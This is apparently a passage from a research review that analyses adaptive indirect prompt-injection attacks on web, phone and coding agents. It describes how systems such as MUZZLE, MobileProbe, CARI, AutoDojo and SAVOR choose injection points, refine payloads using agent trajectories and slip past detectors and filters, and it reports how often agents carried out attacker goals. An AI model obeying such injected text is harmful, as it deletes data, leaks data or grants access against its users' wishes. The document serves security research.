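The last column adds up to the 44 attacks in the paper's abstract, and a person checked each one. GPT-4o often abandoned the attacker's goal partway, especially when the next step was to delete something. GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-VL completed every attacker goal they adopted. On Gitea, Agent-E completed seven of nine adopted goals, while BrowserUse with the same model completed three of eleven. This is probably because Agent-E's planner receives only a report of whether each step succeeded, so it can't detect that the browser component is pursuing the attacker's goal. These groups are small, and both GPT models are now old.

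One successful search on Postmill took about 15 minutes. Running the agent took about a third of that time, setting up and resetting the sandbox took slightly more than a third, and refining the payload took two minutes. The paper doesn't report the cost in money.

MUZZLE succeeded in 44 of its 100 searches, which is a search success rate of 44 per cent, not an attack success rate. A single search could include up to six full runs and many trials on the bare model, so the rate depends on how long MUZZLE keeps trying. The 44 successes come from 19 of the 20 combinations of agent, task and goal, so many are further payloads for a goal that MUZZLE had already achieved on the same agent.

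A search also stops at its first success, which may be luck. To check this, the researchers reran some of the successful attacks ten times on each of three sites. The attacks worked in 26 of 30 runs (86.7 per cent), while a fixed template from WASP, an earlier benchmark for web agents, worked in six. This is good evidence that the payloads were reliable once found, but the researchers chose only goals for which they already had a working attack, so the 86.7 per cent does not include failed searches.

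### Which parts of the trajectory helped?

*MUZZLE* reports cumulative results after each round for 55 searches against BrowserUse with GPT-4o. Nine of the 18 successes came in the first full run, five after one revision, and four over the next four rounds. The number of searches in which the agent adopted the attacker's goal rose only from 40 to 43, so the later rounds mostly turned partial successes into complete ones. A trajectory should help with this because it shows the step at which the agent stopped. But some of those attacks might have succeeded if MUZZLE had run the first payload again, which the researchers did not test.

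They did test the choice of location, in an attack that tried to make the agent add an unauthorised collaborator on Gitea. With revisions switched off, they tried three ways of choosing the page element and three ways of writing the payload, five times each. Only the full method, with a ranked element and an optimised payload, had any effect. In those five runs, the agent adopted the goal three times and completed it twice.

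The alternatives were weak, though. Random choice often picked buttons or links, where the attacking agent could not write anything. The fixed choice was the title of an issue (a bug report or request), which was too short for the payloads. MUZZLE usually chose the comment box, as a person familiar with the site might have done. The experiment shows that an attacker can use a trajectory to automate this choice, but not that this works better than a sensible choice by a person.

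Fitting the payload to its surroundings may also make it harder to detect. After the attacks, the researchers ran nine detectors on recorded pages. DataSentinel caught 32 per cent of the pages that held a payload and wrongly flagged 5.5 per cent of clean ones. The only detector that caught more also flagged 98 per cent of clean pages. Llama Guard 4 recognised about 60 per cent of the payloads on their own but only 14 per cent inside a page. MUZZLE had not optimised its payloads against any of these detectors.

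### Scoring the screens of a phone

An injection location that works against one agent may be useless against another, because agents take different routes through the same task. *Mobile Probe* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens with agents that operate phone apps. When a security expert chose a fixed location for each payload, the agents never reached it in 12.0 to 22.9 per cent of cases. A benchmark with fixed locations would count those cases as resisted attacks.

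Their system, MobileProbe, first records the agent's normal run and marks the screens where an outsider could place content. A language model then rates each marked screen from 1 to 5 on three scales:

- Relevance measures how closely the visible content concerns the data or operation that the attacker wants.
- Consequence measures how much depends on the agent's next action. Routine browsing scores 1, and a final or irreversible step scores 5.
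- Fit with the agent's reasoning measures how close the agent's recorded thoughts already are to the attacker's aim.

MobileProbe attacks the screen *t* with the highest average:

$$v(t) = \tfrac{1}{3}\left[\text{Rel}(t) + \text{Crit}(t) + \text{Expl}(t)\right]$$

In an invented example, a user asks the agent to forward an invoice to an accountant, and the attacker wants a copy. The inbox screen, which the agent only scrolls through, might score 3, 1 and 2, averaging 2.0. The invoice screen, which the agent sees just before picking a recipient, might score 5, 4 and 4, averaging 4.3. MobileProbe would choose the invoice screen, even though the agent sees the inbox first.

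The system then writes a varied set of payloads. Two models discard those that look out of place in the app, and the system runs the agent on the rest. A judge rates each run from 0 (ignored) to 3 (fully followed), and the system writes two revised versions of each of the best three payloads. The search stops when a payload succeeds or after 15 live evaluations.

Jin and colleagues tested three agents on 83 cases across 12 apps. The table gives results in per cent:

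| Measure | Gemini-3.1-Pro | Gemini-3.1-Pro with UI-Ins-7B | GUI-Owl-1.5-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payload missed, expert's location | 13.3 | 12.0 | 22.9 |
| Payload missed, location chosen for another agent | 12.0 | 10.8 | 15.7 |
| Payload missed, MobileProbe's location | 4.8 | 3.6 | 6.0 |
| Attack success, static templates | 6.8 | 8.0 | 34.5 |
| Attack success, adapted PAIR | 56.6 | 54.6 | 77.5 |
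| Attack success, MobileProbe | 85.1 | 86.3 | 85.1 |

Some misses remained because an agent does not always follow the same route. Locations chosen from another agent's trajectory were little better than the expert's, except with GUI-Owl, so most of the benefit came from having a record of the target agent's own steps.

All the attacks used MobileProbe's locations, so their success rates do not measure how much the choice of screen contributed. Against Gemini-3.1-Pro, those locations exposed the agent to the payload in 95.2 per cent of cases, compared with 86.7 per cent for the expert's locations. This 8.5-point difference is small compared with the gaps between the attacks' success rates. A well-chosen screen might also make the agent more likely to obey, but Jin and colleagues do not compare such a screen with one picked at random from the marked screens.

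Removing payload revision had a larger effect, cutting success against Gemini-3.1-Pro from 85.1 to 28.5 per cent. It also reduced the number of attempts, so the drop can't be attributed to lost learning alone. A cleaner comparison kept the limit of 15 and removed only the judge's four-level rating. Success fell to 76.3 per cent, and the average number of runs rose from 7.9 to 11.4. Detailed feedback therefore had a moderate effect on the attack's success rate and a larger one on its speed.

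The criteria for success were generous. In 39 of the 83 cases, the attacker controls a repackaged app that displays a fake dialog, and the attack counts as successful if the agent taps the accept button. Text-based attacks that aim to disrupt the user's task count as successful if the task fails. Even without an attack, the three agents failed between 43 and 74 per cent of tasks, so some of these successes may have been ordinary mistakes.

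### Repairing one part of a longer diversion

MUZZLE and MobileProbe each place one payload at a time, while *AgentLAB* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) spreads the attack over several tool results. Its 644 cases cover 28 environments and five types of attack. In one type, task injection, the agent has to carry out the attacker's task alongside the user's.

Agents often reject an instruction that has nothing to do with the user's request. Jiang and colleagues therefore add an intermediate action between the user's task and the attacker's. If the user wants a calendar entry and the attacker wants an email sent, the first inserted text leads the agent to search its inbox, which seems a reasonable part of the job. A second inserted text, in the search results, then leads the agent to send the email.

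The agent's trajectory, which includes its tool calls and reasoning, shows the attacker which part failed. The attacker model rewrites the first text if the agent never performed the search, and the second if the agent searched but did not send the email. The attacker has five iterations per case. Successful texts go into a memory and serve as examples in later cases.

Jiang and colleagues compared this attack with AgentDojo's static payload, which states the attacker's whole task at once:

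| Target model | Static payload | Multi-step diversion |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 | 81.9% | 93.1% |
| Llama-3.1 | 50.7% | 86.8% |
| GPT-4o | 62.5% | 79.9% |
| Gemini-3 Flash | 41.0% | 43.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.1% | 21.5% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The second attack had an intermediate step, adaptive rewriting and more attempts, so we can't tell from the table which of these helped. In a separate test on GPT-4o and Qwen-3, success rose steeply as the attack was allowed more turns, and more gradually with more optimisation steps. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the attack's length matters more than the amount of optimisation. This seems plausible for the range they tested, although their curves start at zero turns, where no attack is possible.

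The published pseudocode gives another reason to doubt that the trajectory helps the attack. Each iteration writes both texts from scratch, runs the agent, and then rewrites the part that failed. In the reported settings, each iteration has only one run, so the next iteration would replace the repaired text before the agent had read it. The actual code may differ, but as written, the procedure makes five fresh attempts, and the diagnosis affects only the text left after the last one. The results are therefore weak evidence that diagnosing failures improved the attack.

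### Reinjection across runs and within one run

These three systems all inject again in each new run, which starts with a fresh agent that has no memory of the last payload. Only the attacker keeps information from earlier runs. The final payload is ordinary static text. Jin and colleagues state that MobileProbe uses trajectories to design the payload, but that whoever plants it does not need to observe the agent. Whether an outsider could obtain those trajectories is a separate question.

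Injecting again within the same run requires a live source, such as a web service that the agent contacts several times. The source can base each reply on the agent's requests so far. The agent keeps its context throughout the run, so the second payload arrives in a conversation that already contains the first. One query to the target can therefore involve several injections.

Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CARI*, study a live source of this kind in software development. A coding agent is repairing a failed test, and the attacker controls a backend service that the test calls. The attacker can't touch the agent's files, tools or instructions. But the agent has to read the service's error messages to do its job, and a malicious message can present the attacker's action as a step towards fixing the error. Slightly simplified, the service follows this rule:

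$$B(x,s) = \begin{cases} \text{ordinary reply} & \text{if } \chi(x,s) = 0 \\ \text{error message} \oplus \text{payload} & \text{if } \chi(x,s) = 1 \end{cases}$$

Here *x* is the agent's request, *s* is whatever else the service can observe, and *χ* is a trigger, such as a particular validation failure. If the agent repeats the request, the service can send the payload again. One attack uses this to keep the agent in a loop of repairs and tests, which increased token use by a factor of more than 2,000.

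Fu and colleagues tested ten attacks in four programming languages on five models, with 15 trials of each combination. The agents carried out the attacker's action in 2,845 of 3,000 trials (94.8 per cent). The rate ranged from 86.3 per cent for GPT-5.4-mini to 99.0 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash. These agents ran in a simple research framework. The attacks succeeded less often against two commercial products, at 61.3 per cent for Codex and 58.7 per cent for Claude Code.

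A payload's location affects whether the agent acts on it, as well as whether the agent reads it. Fu and colleagues put identical text in three places and made sure that it entered the model's input each time. This held constant the chance that the agent reads the payload, which is the first factor in the product at the start of this section. With GPT-5.4-mini, the attack succeeded 8.9 per cent of the time when the text was in a static file, 35.6 per cent when it was in a log and 93.3 per cent when it came back as a response to the agent's own action. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rates were 2.2, 57.8 and 97.8 per cent.

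None of this involves learning from the target. For each attack, Fu and colleagues fixed the trigger and the payload before the trials began. The service reacts to the agent, much as a thermostat reacts to the temperature, but it follows the same rule in the last trial as in the first. An attacker that learns would change the rule itself:

$$B_{n+1} = U(B_n,\ \tau_n)$$

where *τ<sub>n</sub>* is what the attacker observed in run *n* and *U* is the method of revision. In the *CARI* trials, *B* stays constant, so the 94.8 per cent measures how well a prepared rule works and owes nothing to feedback from earlier trials. The same would be true of a more elaborate rule that chose among several payloads according to the agent's state, provided that someone had written all of it in advance. Fu and colleagues did revise some payloads that the commercial products had resisted, and this restored much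 of the lost success. But they made those changes themselves, between runs.

An attacker model controlling a live source could also learn during a run by writing each reply based on the agent's previous requests. It would have less information than MUZZLE, since it couldn't observe the agent's reasoning or its interactions with other tools. If the agent recognised one payload as an attack, that judgement would also still be in its context when the next payload arrived, a problem that attackers working across runs avoid.

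## How much of the success comes from the repeated queries?

MUZZLE, IterInject and most of the other papers on search methods report success rates after many queries to the target. Those queries can raise the success rate in three ways. They give an unreliable payload more chances to work. The attacker can also use the result of one query to write a better payload for the next (guidance), or compare payloads and keep the best one (selection). An attacker who could no longer see any results would lose guidance and selection but keep the extra chances, so it matters how much each contributes.

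### More chances

Suppose each query succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. All *k* queries fail with probability (1−*p*)<sup>*k*</sup>, so the chance of at least one success is

$$P_k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

A payload that works 5 per cent of the time has a 64 per cent chance of working at least once in 20 tries, even if the attacker learns nothing from them.

Real targets differ, which flattens the curve. Suppose half of them give way 10 per cent of the time and the other half never do. The average success rate on the first try is still 5 per cent. After 20 tries, the attacker has broken 88 per cent of the first half and none of the second, or 44 per cent overall, and no number of further queries can take the total above 50 per cent. When *p* varies between targets, with average *p̄*, the success rate after *k* tries is

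$$\bar{P}_k = \mathbb{E}\left[1-(1-p)^k\right] \le 1-(1-\bar{p})^k$$

The inequality holds because extra tries add little against targets that earlier tries have probably already broken, and nothing against targets that can't be broken. We therefore can't predict the success rate after 20 tries from the first-try rate alone.

Damianakis and Psounis measured success by number of attempts for several attackers on the same AgentDojo cases, with an undefended Qwen3.6-35B as the target:

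| Attacker | Do results shape later payloads? | First attempt | Larger budgets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climbing the Hill | No | 42.6% | 84.1% at 41 attempts, 87.4% at 100 |
| PIMiner, library frozen | Yes | 31.9% | 57.3% at 32, 65.4% at 100 |
| AutoPI, sweep only | Only to match the surrounding text | 10.4% | 24.4% at 133 |
| AutoPI, sweep and revisions | Yes | 10.4% | 42.9% at 529 |
| AutoPI, revising the seed | Yes | 10.4% | 67.0% at 529, 68.2% at 601 |

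Climbing the Hill comes closest to testing the effect of extra attempts alone. Its attacker model, trained by reinforcement learning against other targets, writes all its payloads for a case before the first one runs. Its success rate still doubled over 100 attempts, and the later payloads broke 78 per cent of the cases in which the first had failed. Success can therefore rise steeply with the number of queries even when the attacker gets no feedback. PIMiner, which receives the results of its earlier attempts on a case, broke 49 per cent of the cases in which its first attempt had failed. This comparison does not show that feedback is useless, because the two attackers differ in model and training.

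The curve for Climbing the Hill also shows that some cases are much harder to break than others. If each one had a 42.6 per cent chance of breaking per attempt, nine attempts would have broken more than 99 per cent of them. Some of the remaining cases may be impossible to break, because the agent can't complete the attacker's task even when a user asks for it directly. To estimate the highest success rate an attacker could reach, Damianakis and Psounis give the agent each task 50 times as an ordinary request.

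Against Claude Haiku 5.5, the extra attempts added almost nothing. The fixed seed alone broke four of the 97 cases (4.1 per cent), and AutoPI's sweep had broken five after 133 attempts. If every attempt had had a 4.1 per cent chance of success in every case, 133 attempts would have broken nearly all of them.

Some model developers now report how many attempts their own figures are based on. Damianakis and Psounis cite a result from Google DeepMind's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon. Against Gemini 3.8 Flash, an adaptive attacker succeeded in 40 per cent of tool-use scenarios within 150 attempts. An attacker restricted to one technique, which imitates the structure of the conversation, succeeded in 64 per cent. The first attacker seems to have used many of its attempts on weaker techniques, so the number of attempts is hard to interpret without knowing how the attacker used them.

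### Withholding the attacker's history

To isolate the effect of feedback, an experimenter would test the same attacker with and without it, allowing the same number of queries each time. Any difference in success would then come from what the attacker learned. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026), a benchmark presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, includes a test close to this.

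The benchmark has 21 scenarios, 11 of which involve indirect prompt injection. The others include data leaks and insecure output. An attacker model has up to 15 rounds to make a defending model break a rule of its task, for example by giving a particular vendor a high audit score. A program checks each response. The defender starts every round in a fresh session, while the attacker keeps its earlier attempts, the defender's responses and the feedback from scoring. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both roles, in 945 battles total. The defenders have no tools, so a successful attack can only produce a forbidden answer, not an action.

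| Defender | Success in the first round | Success within 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

In the abstract on the conference's website, Jain and colleagues give a slightly higher range for 15 rounds, 8.3 to 19.0 per cent, and the same 0 to 1 per cent for the first round.

Extra chances alone could produce much of the rise, even though it looks like strong evidence of learning. An attack with a 0.55 per cent chance of success per round would succeed within 15 rounds 7.9 per cent of the time, and could easily fail in all 315 first rounds against Opus.

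The timing of the successes is a better test. If the attacker learns nothing, the share of battles it wins in round *k* is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,p\,(1-p)^{k-1}\right]$$

Without guidance from earlier rounds, the chance that an attack first succeeds in round *k* can only fall as *k* grows, because the easiest targets break first. The first of 15 rounds should therefore produce at least a fifteenth of the successes, or about seven of the 108 in this experiment, but it produced three. A shortfall that large would arise by chance about one time in fifteen, so the timing is only weak evidence of guidance. MUZZLE's successes against BrowserUse with GPT-4o followed the pattern expected from chance alone, with half in the first full run and fewer later.

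The choice of scenarios also favours the later rounds. Jain and colleagues tested draft scenarios for the benchmark and revised them so that successful attacks could emerge over several rounds.

The test of the attacker's history is much more convincing. On three scenarios, an attacker limited to 15 attempts won 13 of 36 battles when it could see its earlier attempts and the defender's responses, and none of 36 when it could not. A gap this wide would almost never arise by chance.

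However, the attacker without a history could not see its own earlier payloads either, so it may have written much the same thing 15 times. Some of the benefit of the history could come from avoiding repetition, which requires no information about the target. A cleaner control would show the attacker all its earlier payloads but hide the results.

MobileProbe, the attack on phone agents, succeeded somewhat less often and took longer when it ran without its judge's rating but with the same limit on runs. Most of its successes would also have come from a search with less feedback, only later. By contrast, uninformed attempts never worked in the three scenarios from Jain and colleagues. Feedback probably matters most on targets where a payload written without it has almost no chance of working, which are also the targets where a larger budget alone helps least.

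Guidance also helps less if the target retains earlier exchanges. In another test, with Opus as the attacker, Jain and colleagues let the defender keep the whole conversation, and the attacker's success rate fell from 57.4 to 31.5 per cent. It fell further, to 14.8 per cent, when they rewrote the attacker's instructions to suit a continuing dialogue. Each figure comes from 54 battles. An attacker would face this kind of target when injecting repeatedly within a single run, but not when starting a new run for each attempt.

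Jain and colleagues found that three attacker models together produced 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful inputs as the best one alone, probably because the three fought three times as many battles, not because their attacks were more varied. The number of distinct inputs against each defender (25, 30 and 53) equals the number of battles won, since two models almost never write exactly the same text. Three equally good attackers would have tripled the count by this measure, even if they had all used the same trick.

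### What iteration added in IterInject

*IterInject* includes an ablation that separates the starting payload from the loop that revises it. The target was Qwen3.5-27B on InjecAgent, with 120 cases of direct harm and 128 of data theft:

| Configuration | Direct harm | Data theft, both steps | Average iterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw instruction | 0.0% | 6.3% | 0 |
| Iteration only | 18.3% | 10.9% | 3.94 |
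| Seed only | 24.2% | 18.8% | 1 |
| Seed and iteration | 66.7% | 34.4% | 2.45 |
| Seed, iteration and full history | 69.2% | 60.2% | 2.69 |

A good disguise alone raised the success rate more than repeatedly revising a plain instruction. Combining the two raised it to 66.7 per cent on direct harm, compared with the 42.5 per cent expected from adding their separate gains. Chen and colleagues call this effect "super-additive" and conclude that iteration works best when the initial payload is already effective.

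That conclusion may be right, but a sum is the wrong comparison for repeated attempts. Four independent attempts, each with a 24.2 per cent chance of success, would succeed at least once 67 per cent of the time, and IterInject allows up to ten runs for each of ten seeds. The combined result is therefore about what a few extra attempts would produce if every case were equally vulnerable.

Those chances must have come from changing the payload's text. Chen and colleagues set the target's temperature, which controls the randomness in its choice of words, to zero, so repeating the same payload would nearly always have the same effect. To find out whether the diagnostic labels helped the attacker model decide what to change, someone would have to give the same model the same number of rewrites without the labels.

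AgentVigil is a rough substitute for that control because its LLM rewrites payloads without seeing the results. On the same target, it succeeded in 48.3 per cent of the direct-harm cases, while the full version of *IterInject* succeeded in 69.2 per cent. Their success rates on data theft were close, at 58.6 and 60.2 per cent respectively. AgentVigil could try at most 30 new payloads per case, well below *IterInject*'s limit, so extra attempts may explain part of *IterInject*'s lead on direct harm.

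In the last row of the table, giving the attacker model the full history added only three successes on direct harm but 33 on data theft, while the average number of iterations barely changed. The gain on data theft is the clearest sign of guidance in the ablation. Chen and colleagues suggest that the history lets the attacker model see which of the two steps an earlier payload achieved. Yet AgentVigil reached nearly the same rate on data theft without showing its LLM any history, so guidance was not the only way to get that result.

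The averages in the last column understate how many queries the attack used. For the same target, an appendix to *IterInject* reports that successful attacks took an average of 4.65 iterations on direct harm and 1.23 on data theft, counting the starting payload as the first. Cases that never succeed use far more. If the agent ignores every payload, the ten seeds take 30 target queries in total, not counting any new seeds.

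How much revision contributes also depends on how strong the benchmark's own payload is. On AgentDojo, where the static payload is fairly strong, only 30 per cent of IterInject's successes needed a revised payload. On InjecAgent, where the search starts from a plain instruction, 616 of 635 successes (97 per cent) were additional to those the starting payload achieved.

### Two, six and twelve iterations of AutoDojo

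An iteration in IterInject runs the agent once, while an iteration in AutoDojo runs it on every user task that reads the source. AgentDojo's banking setting has 16 user tasks and nine attacker goals, so one AutoDojo iteration can take 16 target queries per goal, or 144 across all nine goals. The default six iterations can take 96 queries per goal, or 864 in total, plus the queries that score the starting payloads.

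Ma and colleagues varied the number of iterations against a GPT-4o-mini agent that used PIGuard, a classifier that removes suspicious sentences from tool results:

| Iterations | Target queries per banking goal | Success rate, all three settings |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Up to 32 | 26.0% |
| 6 | Up to 96 | 28.0% |
| 12 | Up to 192 | 30.8% |

AutoDojo achieved most of its success in the first two iterations, after which its success rate was 26.0 per cent. The static payload never succeeded against this filter. Because AutoDojo must return a newly written payload, the 26.0 per cent comes entirely from the first two rewrites, though these could build on starting payloads from earlier attacks. The next ten iterations succeeded in 19 more of the 389 cases and used up to 3,890 more target queries. Banking and Slack had stopped improving by the sixth iteration, while travel made most of its gains after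 it.

Even those 19 cases combine the effect of guidance with the effect of making more attempts. A search that writes twelve payloads and keeps the best will usually beat one that writes two, even if it learns nothing from earlier attempts. The difference of 4.8 percentage points is also only about one and a half standard errors if the cases are treated as independent. They are probably less informative than independent cases would be, because all the cases with the same goal share a payload.

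Ma and colleagues also gave AutoDojo a separate result for each user task instead of a total. Its success rate on travel tasks rose from 8.6 to 15.7 per cent, or from 12 cases to 22. But AutoDojo could then also write a different payload for each task, so some of the gain may come from payloads that better fit the user's request rather than from the extra feedback.

Overall success fell from 28.0 to 23.4 per cent when the attacker model received the richest feedback, which showed whether the filter had blocked a payload or the agent had ignored it, and included the filter's internal scores. Ma and colleagues explain that the attacker model concentrated on getting past the filter, and its payloads became less effective at directing the agent. Zhan and colleagues handled the same conflict in their white-box attack by combining both aims in one loss, but AutoDojo's attacker model had to balance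 them itself. The fall is about as large as the gain from ten extra iterations and just as uncertain, but it is a reason to doubt that more information always helps.

The choice of attacker model mattered about as much as the number of iterations. With six iterations, the success rate was 28.0 per cent with Gemini-3.1-Pro as the attacker, 26.2 per cent with DeepSeek-v4-Flash and 24.9 per cent with DeepSeek-v4-Pro.

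### Does the winning payload work again?

If an attacker writes ten payloads that each work 10 per cent of the time and runs each one once, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one succeeds. A payload that succeeds looks better than the others, but it still works only 10 per cent of the time, just as they do.

Selection improves the payload only if the candidates really differ. If their true success rates have mean *μ* and variance *σ*², a payload chosen because it succeeded once will succeed on a fresh run with probability

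$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[p^2]}{\mathbb{E}[p]} = \mu + \frac{\sigma^2}{\mu}$$

In the example, the variance is zero and the answer is 10 per cent. If one payload in ten instead works 55 per cent of the time and the rest work 5 per cent, the mean is still 10 per cent, but the chosen payload works 32.5 per cent of the time on average. A few more runs would help tell the two kinds apart, because the better payload would fail five times in a row only 2 per cent of the time, while a weak one would do so 77 per cent of the time.

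The same bias affects a count of successes over many tasks, though less severely. If six payloads all have a true success rate of 25 per cent and each runs on 16 user tasks, the best will score about 39 per cent on average. A final test on fresh runs removes this bias. For Progent and DRIFT, two system-level defences, Ma and colleagues used one auxiliary model during the search and another for the reported results, so they evidently ran such a test.

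Success within a budget shows how often a persistent attacker gets through at least once, which matters when one break is enough, as with a stolen password. Success on a fresh run shows how dangerous the finished payload is on a page that many agents will each read once. The two rates can differ widely, and an evaluation that stops at the first success measures only success within the budget.

Several studies reran their successful attacks. Jain and colleagues replayed the recorded input sequences from 62 successful battles, running each one three times against each of the three defenders. Against the original defender, 67.2 per cent of the replays succeeded. Each sequence included the failed attempts that preceded the successful one, so a replay had more than one chance to succeed. However, the test of success was stricter than in the original battles.

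| Work | Result of the search | Result of running the attack again |
|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | 108 of 945 battles won | 67.2% of replays succeeded |
| *METAPI* | 71–76% of attacks worked at least once | 44–50% worked |
| Hofer and colleagues, TAP on Qwen3-4B | Payloads that the judge rated successful | 52% worked |
| *MUZZLE* | 44 of 100 searches succeeded | 26 of 30 runs of selected winners succeeded |

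Roughly a third of the successes disappeared in the first two studies. In the third, part of the loss comes from the judge's mistakes rather than from luck. MUZZLE's payloads held up best, but only on selected goals.

The replays by Jain and colleagues also show that much of what the search finds is specific to its target. Only 11.8 per cent of the replays against the other two defenders succeeded. The success rate depended heavily on the direction of transfer. Sequences that beat GPT-5.4 worked against Gemini in 26 of 36 replays, while those that beat Gemini worked against GPT-5.4 in 6 of 114.

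IterInject and AutoPI stop at the first success, so their main results measure success within a budget. Their Qwen targets used little or no randomness, which makes a lucky success less likely than in ordinary use. Damianakis and Psounis replayed AutoPI's winning payloads, but with a defence added. On 351 cases that AutoPI had broken, one unchanged payload per case succeeded again 7.7 per cent of the time with Progent, 2.6 per cent with DRIFT and 8.3 per cent with ROPE, another system-level defence. The defences probably account for most of that drop, but measuring their effect would also require the success rate of the same payloads on a fresh run without them.

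## What can an attacker do who cannot query the target repeatedly?

An attacker who plants a payload in a hotel review can't choose when an agent will read it, and usually learns nothing if the attack fails. The attacker can still learn from whatever the target reveals, and can do most of the learning beforehand on other agents or other tasks.

### What an outsider can see

The published attacks differ in how much they expect the attacker to observe:

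| Attack | What the attacker observes | Who could observe this outside a laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| AutoDojo, from Ma and colleagues | The number of successes, but not the number of failures | Anyone whose goal sends something back to them, such as a payment |
| *IterInject* | The agent's tool calls, their results and its reply, but no internal values | Mainly someone who runs the agent themselves |
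| *MUZZLE* | All traffic between a local copy of the agent and its language model, during discovery | Someone who runs the agent and can intercept its traffic |

AutoDojo assumes the least, but its success count is more useful in a benchmark than it would be on a real web page. Every payload in the benchmark runs on the same user tasks, so the one with more successes also has the higher success rate. On a web page, the number of agents that read each payload varies. Suppose 200 agents read one payload in a busy week and 3 per cent of them pay the attacker, while 50 agents read a second payload in a quiet week and 8 per cent of them pay. The attacker receives six payments from the first and four from the second, and so keeps the first, even though its success rate is lower.

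Achieving the attacker's goal must also leave a trace that the attacker can check, such as an email sent to the attacker. If the goal is to delete a file in someone's private account, the attacker can't tell a successful payload from one that no agent ever read.

*IterInject* assumes that the attacker doesn't know the user's request or the system prompt, but does see the tool calls and their results. However, an attacker who can't see what a stranger asks their agent to do will rarely see its tool calls and results either. An agent that works in public, for example by posting changes to an open code repository, might reveal some of them. Otherwise, the attacker would need to be the agent's user.

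### Querying a copy instead of the deployed agent

An attacker can buy a subscription to the product the victim uses, or install the same software. They can fill an inbox with test messages, plant a payload in one and ask the agent to read it. They see what any user sees and can repeat the test as often as they can afford. The intended victim sees none of the failures, although the company that runs the model might notice them. The finished payload then needs only one run of the victim's agent.

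Developing an attack against a copy of the target works less well the more the copy differs from the target. The attacker may have the right model but the wrong system prompt, tools or defence, and will usually have to guess the user's request.

Ma and colleagues' results contain a small test of an imperfect copy. DRIFT, one of the system-level defences they attacked, uses an auxiliary language model to plan the agent's tool calls and to check each step against the plan. To save money, they used an open model in this role while AutoDojo was searching for payloads, and switched to GPT-4o for the reported results. AutoDojo's payloads still did better than the static attack:

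| Agent's model, with DRIFT | Static attack | AutoDojo |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.6% | 6.4% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.3% | 1.5% |

Ma and colleagues regard these rates as a lower bound on what an attacker with an exact copy would achieve. However, the mismatch was fairly mild because the agent's own model was the same throughout.

### How SAVOR learns before it attacks

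SAVOR, which Hou and colleagues published in August 2026, learns only before testing. For each test case, it writes one payload, the target agent runs once, and SAVOR never receives the result.

The method starts from a set of training runs. On Agent Security Bench (ASB), there are 1,600 runs, covering 320 attacker tools with payloads in five fixed styles for each. A language model analyses successes and failures separately. For a success, it reads the payload and its context, then records how the payload presented the attacker's goal, how forceful it sounded, how well it fitted the user's task and whether any wording looked suspicious. For a failure, it also reads the trajectory, then records why the agent did not call the attacker's tool, the underlying cause, what made the case difficult and how a later payload might improve.

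SAVOR next groups the notes by context into cells, each combining one agent role with one topic of attack. A cell might hold every case in which the attacker targets a financial assistant with a goal involving customer records. Because this grouping means a lesson is not tied to the tool that produced it, the attacker can apply the lesson to a tool it has never used. The ASB runs had 19 cells.

For each cell, a language model writes three candidate sets of advice. It draws one from the successes, one from the failures and one from both. A set contains up to three general statements about how to write a payload, with no finished payloads. SAVOR then tests the candidates on validation cases, whose tools do not appear in training. For each candidate, it writes one payload per case and runs the target once. The candidate with the highest success rate wins the cell:

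$$w_c = \arg\max_{b}\ r_{c,b}$$

Here *r<sub>c,b</sub>* is the success rate of candidate *b* on the validation cases in cell *c*. The language model that wrote the candidates then merges the winning advice into the strategy memory *M<sub>c</sub>*. The model can keep, add, revise or retire a statement, or attach a condition to it. SAVOR can repeat this cycle, but Hou and colleagues freeze the memory after one round and report results from that point.

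At test time, SAVOR looks up the cell for the new case *i*, composes advice *s<sub>i</sub>* from the memory and writes the payload *p<sub>i</sub>*:

$$s_i = H(M_{c(i)},\ x_i), \qquad p_i = G(s_i,\ x_i)$$

*H* and *G* are language models, and *x<sub>i</sub>* is what the attacker knows before the run: the user's request, the agent's role, the attacker's goal, and the name and description of the attacker's tool.

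The validation step can easily pick the wrong candidate. ASB has 200 validation cases, or about ten per cell if they are spread evenly. Suppose one candidate would succeed 70 per cent of the time and another 50 per cent. With ten independent cases each, the worse one would still score higher about one time in eight.

### SAVOR's results against attacks with five queries

Hou and colleagues tested SAVOR on ASB and on OpenClaw-IPI, a benchmark they built for the study. OpenClaw-IPI covers legal, finance, security and software-operations settings, with mock tools that execute and change stored data. An attack counts as successful only if the execution record shows the right action on the right target. The agent's instructions also include a warning that tool results may contain malicious text.

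They compared SAVOR with RedAgent and IterInject, which the paper says were allowed five target queries per case, and with four other attacks that learn in advance and then get one query. The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over two simple prompt-level defences:

| Benchmark and target model | Static payload | RedAgent | IterInject | Best of the four other frozen attacks | SAVOR |
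|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASB, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 50.0 | 65.0 | 58.5 | 68.5 | 80.3 |
| ASB, Qwen3.5-Flash | 28.3 | 41.8 | 39.5 | 52.3 | 57.8 |
| ASB, GPT-5.4-mini | 47.0 | 53.3 | 49.0 | 52.3 | 56.5 |
| OpenClaw-IPI, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 41.7 | 45.8 | 60.8 | 75.0 | 82.5 |
| OpenClaw-IPI, Qwen3.5-Flash | 26.7 | 47.5 | 34.2 | 53.3 | 60.8 |
| OpenClaw-IPI, GPT-5.4-mini | 38.3 | 21.7 | 41.7 | 46.7 | 49.2 |

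Across the three models, SAVOR averaged 64.9 per cent on ASB and 64.2 per cent on OpenClaw-IPI. RedAgent averaged 53.4 and 38.3 per cent, and IterInject 49.0 and 45.6 per cent.

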